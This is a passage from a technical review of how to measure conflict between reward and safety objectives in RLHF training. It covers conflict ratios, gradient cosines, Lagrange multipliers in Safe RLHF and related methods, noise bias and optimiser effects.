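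They also use a pairwise measure that avoids the group average. Two responses conflict if each beats the other on one score, regardless of the other responses in the group. In the table, response 1 conflicts with each of the others, response 2 beats or equals responses 3 and 4 on both scores, and responses 3 and 4 are tied. Three of the five untied pairs conflict, or 60%. Adding the flat refusal raises this to six of nine, or 67%, a much smaller change than in the conflict ratio.

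The correlation can also change because the policy has improved. Hu and colleagues trained a coding model with one reward for running without errors and another for passing every test. A program must run to pass, so the logical relationship between the rewards is fixed. For these two rewards the correlation is

√(p(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)))

where r is the share of programs that run and p the share that pass. In their experiment r stayed between about 0.92 and 0.96 while p rose from 0.36 to 0.54, and the measured correlation rose as well. With r at 0.94, the formula gives an increase from 0.19 to 0.27. A drifting correlation between reward and safety could likewise come from changing success rates, so the log should include the average scores alongside it.

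### Did the detected conflicts matter?

*GD²PO* starts from GDPO and tests what happens when training ignores the conflicting responses. Its strict filter drops every response whose reward and safety advantages have opposite signs. A softer filter measures how much of the signal survives when the advantages are added:

|a_i + b_i| / (|a_i| + |b_i|)

This value equals 1 when the signs agree and approaches 0 as the advantages cancel. After separate standardisation, it is 0.07 for response 1, far below the threshold of 0.8 used in the main helpfulness-safety experiments. Both versions also give a prompt less weight when they drop many of its responses.

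The paper tested the strict filter on Qwen2.5-7B with four and eight responses per prompt. Averaging its results over HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca prompts gives:

| Responses per prompt | Strict filter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 5.065 | 6.136 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.164 | 6.243 |
| 8 | No | 5.155 | 6.240 |
| 8 | Yes | 5.193 | 6.252 |

With four responses, filtering improved both scores by about 0.1. Sampling eight responses without a filter improved them almost as much, and adding the filter then raised them by only 0.04 and 0.01. Yet the conflict ratio was generally higher with eight responses, so the filter should have helped more there if conflict were the main cause of lower scores. A better explanation may be that four responses give noisy advantages, and dropping the doubtful ones removes some of the noise. The paper doesn't report variation between runs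 for this task, so the smallest gains could also be chance. Fang and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between GD²PO and GDPO.

An experiment on tool calling gave results in the same direction. Training only on the half of the responses with the least cancellation gave 61.84% accuracy, compared with 60.67% for the half with the most cancellation and 61.57% for GDPO on all the responses. GDPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points across five runs, so these differences are not convincing.

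Conflicting responses can also be very good. Xu and colleagues found that 23.22% of the responses the filter removed in their two-reward run contained exactly the right tool calls. A high conflict ratio is therefore a reason to read some of the flagged responses, but weak evidence that training on them does harm.

### From scores to gradients

The policy gradient shows what the correlation leaves out. Write v_i for ∇ log π(y_i|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response i more probable. On the first minibatch after sampling, and leaving out the KL penalty, the gradients estimated from one group are

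g_r = (1/G) Σ a_i v_i and g_s = (1/G) Σ b_j v_j

Multiplying them gives

g_r · g_s = (1/G²) Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · v_j)

The sum runs over every pair of responses, including each response with itself. The factor v_i · v_j measures how much a small step that makes response i more probable also makes response j more probable. The score correlation uses only the products a_i b_i, which come from pairing each response with itself.

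If the v_i all have the same length and are at right angles, the terms for pairs of different responses vanish and the gradient cosine equals ρ. The cosine also equals ρ if the v_i have the same length and every pair of them has the same inner product, because the advantages sum to zero and so the common part cancels. The serial-killer example with three equally likely responses meets this second condition, and its correlation and cosine are both 0.76.

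Real responses rarely do. Two answers with the same opening and structure push many parameters in the same direction. Suppose that all four v_i in the table have length 1, and that only responses 1 and 2 overlap, with an inner product of 0.9. The double sum is then

2 × (−1) × 1 + 2 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.2

and the gradient cosine is about −0.18, much weaker than the score correlation of −0.58. The network can hardly make the unsafe answer more likely without also making the similar, safe one more likely. If responses 3 and 4 also had inner products of 0.6 with response 1 and 0.3 with response 2, the sum would be +0.4. The gradients would agree, although the scores conflict.

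Gradient lengths matter too. If one response's gradient doubles in length, its product with itself counts four times as much.

A test problem from Ichihara and colleagues produces an even larger gap. The policy chooses among 50 options, each with a hidden value. The first reward is that value plus a lot of noise. The second is the value plus less noise, minus a tenth of the first reward. If the policy chooses evenly among the options, the reward formulas imply a correlation of about −0.54. But the expected second reward is exactly 0.9 times the expected first, so the true gradients point in the same direction (a cosine of 1). The negative correlation comes entirely from the first reward's noise, part of which is subtracted from the second. An automatic judge that grades helpfulness and safety in a single, slightly random verdict could cause the same error.

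### When every response gets the same safety score

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the standardised scores to zero when all the responses in a group have the same safety score. The group then has no safety gradient, as with the policy that always gives response B to the serial-killer prompt. The correlation is also undefined and no signs can disagree, so the group would show no conflict even if the reward model strongly favoured the most detailed of four dangerous answers.

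Yes-or-no safety scores make such ties common. In the AgentDojo experiment, 3.85% of attacks succeeded before training. At that rate, at least 85% of groups of four would contain no successful attack, assuming the four attempts at each task are independent. Teams should record tied groups as missing. If 70 of 100 groups are tied on safety and 15 of the other 30 have a negative correlation, the conflict rate is 50% among the untied groups, but counting ties as agreement would lower it to 15%.

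Wang and colleagues use the word "saturated" for a different situation, in which an objective's average over the batch is close to its maximum. Its scores may still vary within groups, and separate standardisation then gives those differences full influence. Their method reduces this influence by multiplying the objective's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the average has moved from the bottom of the score's range to the top, between 0 and 1, and γ sets the strength of the reduction.

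Suppose s is 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and a response has standardised advantages of +2 on safety and −1 on helpfulness. With equal weights, the advantages sum to +1, so the update reinforces the response. With γ = 1, the weighted sum is 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, so the update discourages it. The advantages have opposite signs in both cases, so the conflict ratio is the same and can't by itself show which objective the update favours. Wang and colleagues note that reversing one response's advantage need not reverse the whole update, and that their rule doesn't protect an objective that has already reached a high level. Applied to safety, the rule would reduce its weight just as the policy became mostly safe.

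### Missing responses and other prompts

The scores cover only the responses that the policy sampled. A dangerous answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 4% of groups of four and 47% of groups of 64. Its probability can rise even when the policy doesn't sample it, because an update that reinforces one answer also reinforces others with similar gradients. Sampling larger groups on a fixed set of dangerous prompts would reveal more of these answers, but no practical sample would reveal them all.

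Training on one prompt also changes the responses to others. The inner product for a whole batch includes terms that pair a reward advantage on one prompt with a safety advantage on another. A batch of 512 prompts has 262,144 ordered pairs of prompts, and the correlation within groups covers only the 512 that pair a prompt with itself. Most of the omitted terms may be close to zero, but together they could outweigh the terms for those 512 pairs.

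Such effects can be large, as when Zhang and colleagues made Llama less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless mathematics problems. Comparing the solutions with one another would not have revealed the harm, because it appeared on prompts that were not in the training data.

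## What do cost curves and the Lagrange multiplier show?

A team can catch that kind of harm by tracking average cost on a fixed set of prompts that includes dangerous ones, because the average will rise whichever training prompts caused it. Most runs with two signals already log average reward and average cost, and a constrained run also logs its Lagrange multiplier. People can easily read too much into these numbers. The multiplier directly measures the trade-off only if the run has converged and a few other conditions hold.

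### Reward and cost against KL distance

KL divergence from the starting model is a better horizontal axis than training steps for comparing runs with different learning rates. It measures how far the policy has moved, and a higher learning rate moves the policy further in the same number of steps.

The three responses to the serial-killer prompt show what such a plot can look like. Their rewards were 1, 2 and −3, and their costs (the safety scores with the sign reversed) are −2, 1 and 4. Suppose the starting policy gives each a probability of one third, and training raises reward alone with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy then multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* with the safety term switched off. Lowering β moves the policy further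 from the start:

| β | KL distance | Reward | Cost | Change in cost per unit of reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.71 | 0.21 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.64 | +2.5 |
| Near 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +3.0 |

Both objectives improve until the abusive response C has almost gone. After that, the policy can gain reward only by replacing the refusal A with the full answer B, which adds 3 units of cost per unit of reward. In doing so, it gives up nearly a full point of the safety it had gained earlier. Comparing only the first and last rows would hide this loss, because between them reward rises by 2 and safety does not fall.

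The last column is the most informative but also the noisiest. Late in a run, reward often barely changes between checkpoints, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. It is better to calculate the ratio over a stretch of training long enough for the gain in reward to exceed the noise.

KL distance measures how far the policy moved but not what changed. Of two policies at the same distance, one may use politer wording while the other gives more dangerous instructions. Distances are also comparable only when measured from the same starting model. In each new round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues measured KL from the previous round's model, so distances from different rounds shouldn't be plotted on the same axis.

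### Other reasons for a rising cost

If cost and reward rise together, the cause may be something other than reward optimisation, such as a change in the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy averages a cost of +4 on dangerous prompts and −3 on ordinary ones. If the share of dangerous prompts goes from 20% to 40%, its average cost rises from −1.6 to −0.2 without any change in the policy. This matters in practice because Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix before every round. Measuring cost on a fixed set of prompts removes the problem.

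Other parts of the training loss can also raise cost. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting model, which may have been unsafe, as Alpaca-7B was. Dai and colleagues also trained on general instruction data in all three rounds, with weights of 8, 2 and 1 respectively. If that data makes the model more compliant, it could raise cost independently of the reward model.

Two short runs from the same checkpoint would separate these causes. One continues as before, and the other drops the reward term but keeps everything else the same, including the prompts, the KL penalty, the other losses and the weight on safety. If cost rises only in the first run, optimising the reward is causing the rise. In constrained training, the team also has to freeze the multiplier in both runs. Otherwise it will adjust to the missing reward, and the runs will also differ in their weight on safety.

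### How Safe RLHF updates its multiplier

The Lagrangian method turns the limit on average cost into a penalty:

combined objective = reward − λ · (cost − limit)

The policy tries to raise this quantity, while the multiplier λ moves to lower it, which is why λ grows when cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't. In Safe RLHF, the appendix by Dai and colleagues gives these steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
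2. PPO calculates separate advantages for the two scores and moves the policy along (g_r + λ · g_s) / (1 + λ).
3. The algorithm adds the new costs to a moving average and subtracts the limit, which gives the excess cost.
4. The multiplier changes according to ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α · λ · excess, where α is its learning rate.

Dividing by 1 + λ in the second step stops the updates from growing with the multiplier, but it also reduces the weight on reward. When λ is 9, reward has a tenth of the total weight. A reward curve that flattens while λ is high may therefore mean only that training has nearly stopped optimising reward, and the reward and cost gradients could still agree.

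In the fourth step, the change in ln(λ) is proportional to λ, so a small multiplier reacts slowly. With α at 0.01, the value in the first round, and cost stuck 2 points above the limit, λ takes about 45 updates to grow from 1 to 10 but about 450 to grow from 0.1 to 1. A rule that added α times the excess to λ would take only 45 updates to go from 0.1 to 1. After a long stretch under the limit, a Safe RLHF run may therefore be slow to respond when cost starts to rise. Dai and colleagues raised α to 0.04 in the next two rounds, which makes the reaction four times faster. The moving average adds some further delay.

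Dai and colleagues plot the Lagrange multiplier λ and the moving-average cost for the first of three rounds, which began with λ at 1 and a cost limit of 0. They use the curves to show that λ falls when the model meets the limit, so training doesn't keep optimising for safety beyond what the constraint requires. This is good evidence that the controller works as intended, but much weaker evidence about the trade-off, because the plot leaves out reward and covers only one round.

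### The multiplier as a price

At a converged optimum, the multiplier is the amount of reward the policy would gain for each extra unit of cost allowed. Let R be the reward of the final policy, and suppose its average cost is exactly at the limit. The penalty is then zero, so its combined objective is also R. If no other policy does better on the combined objective, every other policy satisfies

reward − λ · (cost − limit) ≤ R

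Suppose λ = 0.5 and we tighten the limit by 0.2. Any policy that meets the new limit has a cost at least 0.2 below the old limit, so its reward can be at most R − 0.5 × 0.2, or R − 0.1. Tightening the limit therefore lowers reward by at least 0.1, and for such a small change the loss should be about 0.1. By the same argument, loosening the limit by 0.2 would raise reward by at most 0.1.

At such a point, no small step can improve the combined objective, so g_r + λ · g_s = 0, provided that g_r includes the KL penalty and any other losses. The two gradients should then point in exactly opposite directions, and λ should equal the break-even safety weight from the gradient log. A team that records gradients can use this as a test. If the cosine is far from −1, the multiplier does not yet measure how much reward must be given up for a small gain in safety. In the early updates that Fang and colleagues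 measured, the cosine was about 0.7, so no positive multiplier could have measured this trade-off.

The inequality also assumes that the policy is the best one available for that value of λ. PPO can't guarantee this for a neural network, so in practice the trade-off λ measures applies to policies near the trained one. Response D, which no run sampled, might offer more safety without reducing reward. Some policy must also have a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), or λ may keep growing without settling. Finally, λ must have settled between any minimum and maximum that the software imposes, because a multiplier resting at its minimum reflects only that setting.

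Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost, so the penalty keeps a constant weight of β/2 in the update while the weight on reward shrinks to 1 / (1 + λ). The penalty's strength relative to reward is therefore (1 + λ)β/2. With β at 0.1, this is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3. If a team tightened the limit and trained again, λ would probably settle higher and hold the policy closer to its starting model, so the loss of reward could differ from an estimate based on the original λ.

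λ also depends on the arbitrary units of reward and cost. Doubling every cost and the limit would leave the same policies optimal but halve λ, and tripling every reward would triple it. A λ of 2 in one run and 0.5 in another therefore doesn't mean that the same gain in safety required giving up four times as much reward in the first, unless both runs used the same reward and cost models. Even the λ values from different rounds of Safe RLHF aren't comparable, because each round used newly trained models. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a penalty on large scores when they trained these models, which would tend to shrink the scale.

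The Bradley-Terry formula offers one way to interpret the loss in reward. A gap of 0.1 in reward corresponds to a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so the loss in the example would be barely noticeable. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the reward model is calibrated.

### A price found by one-dimensional search

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* only has to find the multiplier λ and does not train the language model, which removes most of the difficulties above. Its method, LARA, samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward − λ · cost.

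For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as in the first table, with reward − λ · cost in place of reward. Searching over policies therefore reduces to minimising a function of λ alone. The slope of this function is

limit − average cost of the best policy for that λ

Raising λ never raises that average cost, so the slope never falls as λ grows, and any local minimum of the function is also the global one. A binary search can therefore find the best λ. If the cost is above the limit at some λ, the best λ is higher, and if it is below, the best λ is lower. If the cost already meets the limit at λ = 0, the best λ is 0. Trying a new value requires no new text, because the method reweights responses that the frozen model has already generated. The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

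For Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 answers gave these results:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

The multiplier rises steeply as the limit gets stricter. Integrating it between the rows shows that tightening the limit from −3.5 to −4 lowers reward by about 0.15. The next half point lowers reward by at least 0.57 and probably much more, since the multiplier grows tenfold over the second half of that step. A single multiplier gives the slope of the trade-off at one limit, and the slope can change quickly. The frozen model can't reach −5 however much reward is given up, but someone who saw only the multiplier of 0.61 at −4 might expect to get there by giving up a little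 over half a point.

The first row also shows why we cannot tell from a multiplier of zero whether the objectives agree. At a limit of −3, choosing answers for reward alone already gives an average cost of −3.50, so the limit is not binding and the multiplier is zero. The last rows use the same model, reward model and cost model, and there the conflict is severe.

The same thing may have happened to Safe RLHF in the GAPO comparison. The starting Mistral model would already have met a cost limit of zero. Safe RLHF made it more helpful but hardly any safer, which we would expect if the multiplier fell early and stayed low. GAPO made the same starting model much safer, so a larger safety gain was possible.

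These multipliers are in units of reward after the KL penalty, so they include the penalty for moving away from the frozen model. Choosing the best of 20 answers only approximates the policy in the formula, which may be one reason why the average cost is mostly about 0.13 below the limit.

It is also unclear how much of the trade-off a reader of the answers would notice. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of their helpfulness and harmlessness changed little as λ rose from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in evaluation. That is plausible, but the measured trade-off might also partly reflect quirks of those two models.

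### Why the price is wrong during training

A multiplier that changes during training depends on the history of the run. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the multiplier under the usual update as its starting value plus the learning rate times the sum of all past excesses, both positive and negative. A run that was very unsafe in its first hundred steps can therefore still have a high multiplier long afterwards, even if reward and safety no longer conflict.

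In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised the standard multiplier update as integral control, which reacts to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling. It is therefore at its highest when cost reaches the limit, and it pushes cost well below. The multiplier then falls until cost climbs back to the limit, by which point it is too low to stop cost from rising above the limit again.

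Here is an invented cycle in which the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess cost after each update:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost minus limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Multiplier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Updates 1 and 5 are the worst points at which to estimate the trade-off between reward and cost from the multiplier, even though cost is exactly at the limit, because the multiplier is then at its lowest or highest. Its average over the cycle, 0.5, would be a better estimate if the oscillations were small and regular. The reliable sign of convergence is that both curves have gone flat. Stooke and colleagues show a run on a simulated robot in which cost and multiplier stayed a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training, as they do here.

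Starting with the correct multiplier wouldn't solve the problem. As Stooke and colleagues point out, the policy is only partly optimised at each step, so cost may miss the limit and push the multiplier away from its correct value. They damp the oscillations by adding two terms to the multiplier, one for how far cost currently exceeds the limit and one for how fast cost is changing. Both terms vanish once cost settles at the limit, so the final multiplier can still measure the trade-off between reward and cost, but until then it moves with every noisy estimate of cost.

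*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the best multiplier for a fixed policy, which is zero when average cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. The moderate values in training logs come from updating the multiplier in small steps. The paper's method, SDLA, replaces the jump from zero to the maximum with a smooth response that gives extra weight to the costs of high-scoring behaviour. It can start penalising cost before the average crosses the limit, so a positive multiplier under SDLA doesn't show that the limit is binding.

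Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate outside disturbances to the cost and try to cancel them. They also replace the fixed limit with a temporary target that starts at the current cost and gradually tightens. They report up to 74% fewer violations. Early in training, the cost may exceed the final limit and still meet the temporary target, so the log should include that target. Neither controller was tested on language models, where noisy cost models and changing prompts could make the multiplier harder to control.

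### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost allows some answers to be harmful, as long as others are safe enough to offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

Logging each answer's cost exposes the problem. Two useful summaries are the share of answers with a cost above zero and the average excess, which counts every negative cost as zero:

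| Costs of two answers | Average cost | Share unsafe | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1 | 0% | 0 |
| −3, +1 | −1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| −7, +5 | −1 | 50% | 2.5 |

All three pairs satisfy a limit of zero, and the multiplier would change in the same way for each. A policy could move from the first row to the last, becoming needlessly cautious on one prompt and dangerous on the other, without any change in the cost curve. A high-confidence test of average cost, like the one Chittepu and colleagues use, would not detect this either.

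Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the model's average cost started above, close to or below the limit. They used batches of 128 answers and repeated each run with five seeds. On the set where average cost started below the limit, nearly half of the model's answers were unsafe at the start of training, and about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end.

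Their own method, RePO, left only a few unsafe answers per batch. It trains on reward alone for answers with a cost of zero or less, and on a mixture of reward and safety for the rest, so a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. The unsafe answers under Safe RLHF were therefore avoidable, and the average-cost constraint no longer gave the model an incentive to improve.

They also compared the finished models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

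| Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

GPT-4o judged answers to a separate set of prompts, most of them from other safety tests. Safe RLHF finished almost seven points inside its limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers had a positive cost. RePO was safer without being less helpful, so Safe RLHF didn't need to lose helpfulness to be as safe as it was. The RePO run also had a learning rate two and a half times as high and scaled down the reward part of its loss, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the change to the constraint, though Peng and colleagues treat it as a test of that change.

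The multipliers in these runs would have been misleading. Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80 in the Safe RLHF run, so it could never fall below 1, however far cost was under the limit. A reader who interpreted that 1 as the marginal trade-off would conclude that the safety limit was still reducing reward. In RePO, λ grows whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer and never shrinks, so it reflects past violations up to a cap. Peng and colleagues state that it is not a Lagrange multiplier.

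Costs for individual prompts can also help to locate a trade-off. A team can sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model and the current one, then plot each prompt's change in average cost against its change in average reward. Where both rose, the policy may have gained reward by becoming less safe, and the team can read those answers. If reward rose only on ordinary prompts and cost only on dangerous ones, this comparison would show no conflict, and the team would need the branched runs to find out whether optimising the reward raised the cost.

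## When does a gradient measurement mislead?

A gradient log is available at every update, whereas branched runs take hours, but the log can mislead because each gradient is an estimate from a finite batch and the optimiser changes the gradients before moving the policy. Even if the gradients correctly predict the effect of one small step, they may not predict much about the model at the end of training.

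### Noise pulls the cosine towards zero

A gradient computed from a batch is the true gradient plus noise, which depends on the prompts and responses that happened to be in the batch. Let q be the share of the estimate's squared length that comes from the true gradient. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, it makes both of them longer but adds nothing, on average, to their inner product. The result is

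measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(q_r × q_s)

If q is 0.1 for both gradients, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.05. Larger batches help, because the squared length of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size:

| Batch size | Share of squared length from the true gradient | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | −0.05 |
| 4 times | 31% | −0.15 |
| 16 times | 64% | −0.32 |
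| 64 times | 88% | −0.44 |

Two runs with the same conflict can have very different measured cosines between their reward and safety gradients. The measured cosine can also drift towards zero late in training because the true gradients have shrunk while the noise in their estimates hasn't.

Independent noise leaves the sign of the cosine correct on average, but not in every batch. If the estimates are centred on −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one batch in six will have a positive cosine.

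Noise affects the test for a first-order safety loss more, because the test uses the squared norm of g_s. With g_r = (30, 10) and g_s = (−1, 2), adding the two gradients lowers safety by 5 per unit of step size. Suppose noise inflates the logged squared norm of g_s from 5 to 50. The estimated safety change is then a gain of 40. The same noise is in the update and in the gradient used to judge it, so the test measures how well the update suits the responses that produced it, which is like testing a model on its training data.

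A team can correct both errors by splitting the batch into halves A and B, with all the responses to a prompt in the same half, and computing both gradients on each half:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inner product g_r · g_s | Average of g_r(A) · g_s(B) and g_r(B) · g_s(A) |
| Squared norm of g_r | g_r(A) · g_r(B) |
| Squared norm of g_s | g_s(A) · g_s(B) |

Each product combines gradients from different halves, whose noise is independent, so all three estimates are correct on average. A single batch can still give inaccurate estimates, including a negative squared norm, so it is better to average the products over several batches at a fixed checkpoint before dividing to get a cosine. The two halves need about as much computation as one full batch, but the team has to store up to four gradients.

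The cosine between g_r(A) and g_r(B) is also a useful baseline. If two estimates of the reward gradient have a cosine of only 0.1, and so do two estimates of the safety gradient, then even exactly opposed objectives would show a cosine of about −0.1. A measured cosine of −0.05 would then suggest a true cosine of about −0.5.

### Would fewer parameters give a clearer answer?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied why ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe. They compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction from a safety-trained model's weights back to the weights of its pretrained version. Across all the parameters, the cosine was about 0.006. They attributed this near-zero value to the number of dimensions, since vectors in a space with billions of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular.

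Unrelated vectors tend to have cosines near zero in high dimensions, but vectors that share a direction can have a large cosine in any number of dimensions. Fang and colleagues measured cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 while training all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. Even a cosine of 0.006 isn't necessarily negligible. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in magnitude, so 0.006 would be nearly 200 times the chance level. Real gradients are concentrated in far fewer directions, which raises the chance level, and the only way to find out by how much is to measure repeated batches.

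Bach and colleagues proposed a measure called TopK-Cosine, which uses only the 1,000 parameters that safety training changed most within a chosen part of the network. In one weight matrix from the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, it raised the average cosine for examples with large gradients from 0.029 to 0.119. The larger cosine was no more informative, since its correlation with the length of an example's gradient was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the whole matrix. Using fewer parameters also raises the chance level, to about 0.03 for 1,000 parameters.

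Selecting parameters can even reverse the result. With g_r = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 2), keeping only the parameter with the larger safety gradient leaves the second, where the gradients agree, while selecting by reward gradient leaves the first, where they conflict. A subset can help locate a conflict, but assessing a step that changes every parameter requires the full inner product.

### Prompts conflict under a single reward

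Some conflict between gradients is normal even when there is only one objective. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models on mathematics and computed a separate gradient for each prompt in a minibatch. The gradients had a negative cosine in 262 of 563 pairs of prompts (46.5%). Every gradient came from the same reward, but a team that found this rate between reward and safety gradients might take it as a sign of a trade-off.

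Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine half the time. With 563 independent pairs, chance could move that figure by about four percentage points in either direction, so an observed rate of 46.5% is hard to distinguish from no relationship. The conflict rate between reward and safety gradients on individual prompts is therefore informative only when compared with the rates for reward against reward and safety against safety.

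Guo and colleagues also tested whether these conflicts affected how much the model improved. They started from one checkpoint, made a single update with each minibatch, and measured the improvement on a fixed validation set. Minibatches with many conflicts tended to produce smaller improvements, and some made the model worse.

Step size may explain part of this. When gradients point in different directions, their average is shorter. For eight gradients of equal length, the average is about 35% shorter if their mean pairwise cosine is 0 than if it is 0.2. Unless the optimiser compensates, the update is smaller and so is the improvement, even if training on one prompt hasn't undone progress on another.

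GUPO gives less weight to prompts whose gradients are uncertain. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.4% on six mathematics tests when trained with GUPO, compared with 69.6% with GRPO. This gain is surprisingly large, given that the recommended setting never reduces a prompt's weight by more than a tenth. It is also weak evidence about conflict between prompts, because GUPO reduces a prompt's weight when its gradient is uncertain, whether or not it conflicts with the others.

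GUPO's uncertainty estimate can't replace the split-half comparison because it leaves out the noise from sampling responses. GUPO slightly changes the parameters of the last trainable layer and records how much each prompt's gradient varies, but it keeps the responses the same.

### Should both gradients use the same examples?

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that comparing gradients shows how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They tested this by predicting properties of molecules. In one dataset, every molecule was labelled for all 27 types of drug side effect. Side effects that tended to occur together also had similar gradients, with a correlation of 0.94 between co-occurrence and gradient similarity. When the researchers reduced the overlap between the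 tasks' molecules to below about 30%, the correlation fell below 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. They recommend an overlap of at least 40%.

Gradients from separate examples can carry information about how the tasks are related, although Zhang and Cheng's theory claims they carry none. If both sets of examples come from the same distribution, each gradient is correct on average and so is their inner product. The split-half method depends on this. Smaller samples do make the estimate noisier, but Zhang and Cheng attribute half of the decline to the correlations between labels, which they used as the correct answer and which also became less stable as the overlap shrank.

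The main danger is that the examples come from different distributions. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) simulated a target task and two possible helper tasks with different input data. The helper whose inputs resembled the target's improved performance on the target, while the other helper worsened it until that helper had enough examples. Both helpers followed the same underlying rule, so the difference came from their input data.

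The cosine between the reward and safety gradients can mislead if the reward gradient comes from requests for recipes and summaries and the safety gradient comes from requests for help with weapons. The cosine then reflects the difference between the prompts as well as the difference between helpfulness and safety. If the run trains on reward with the first set of prompts and on safety with the second, the inner product correctly predicts how a small reward step affects safety on the weapons prompts. But it doesn't show whether helpful answers to those prompts would have to be less safe.

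Using the same responses for both gradients removes the difference in data but creates another error. If a batch happens to contain an unusually clear answer that scores well on both reward and safety, it pushes both gradients in the same direction. Their noise is then correlated, and the inner product is biased:

average measured inner product = g_r · g_s + average of (noise in g_r · noise in g_s)

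Suppose both true gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. Noise adds 9 to each squared length, and the two noise vectors have a cosine of 0.6. The measured inner product is then −0.5 + 5.4 = 4.9 on average, and the squared lengths are 10, so the measured cosine is about +0.49 and a real conflict looks like strong agreement. If the reward and safety scores tended to oppose each other on individual responses, the bias would be negative and could make the gradients appear to conflict when they don't.

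Fang and colleagues used the same responses for both gradients, so some of the agreement they found may come from shared noise. They don't report a split-half comparison that would show how much. A team can sample two groups of responses to each prompt and use one for each gradient, which keeps the prompts identical without sharing the noise from the responses.

### The optimiser changes the direction

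Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. The updates therefore vary less in size across parameters than the raw gradients do.

This rescaling can change the sign of the predicted effect on safety. Here are three possible scalings of the step for g_r = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 2):

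| Scaling of the two parameters | Safety change, reward step | Safety change, summed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1 | +4 |
| 0.1 and 1 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| 1 and 0.1 | −2.8 | −1.4 |

In the second row, the raw gradients conflict, but the rescaled reward step raises safety. The case in the third row is more dangerous because the raw gradients indicate that the summed step will improve safety, but the rescaled step lowers it.

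The running average also carries earlier gradients into the current update. With a common setting, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of the average, and gradients that are ten or more steps old make up about 35%. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that, because of this, methods that alternate between tasks don't really update for one task at a time. If an RLHF run alternated reward and safety batches, a "safety" update would still move the policy partly along old reward gradients.

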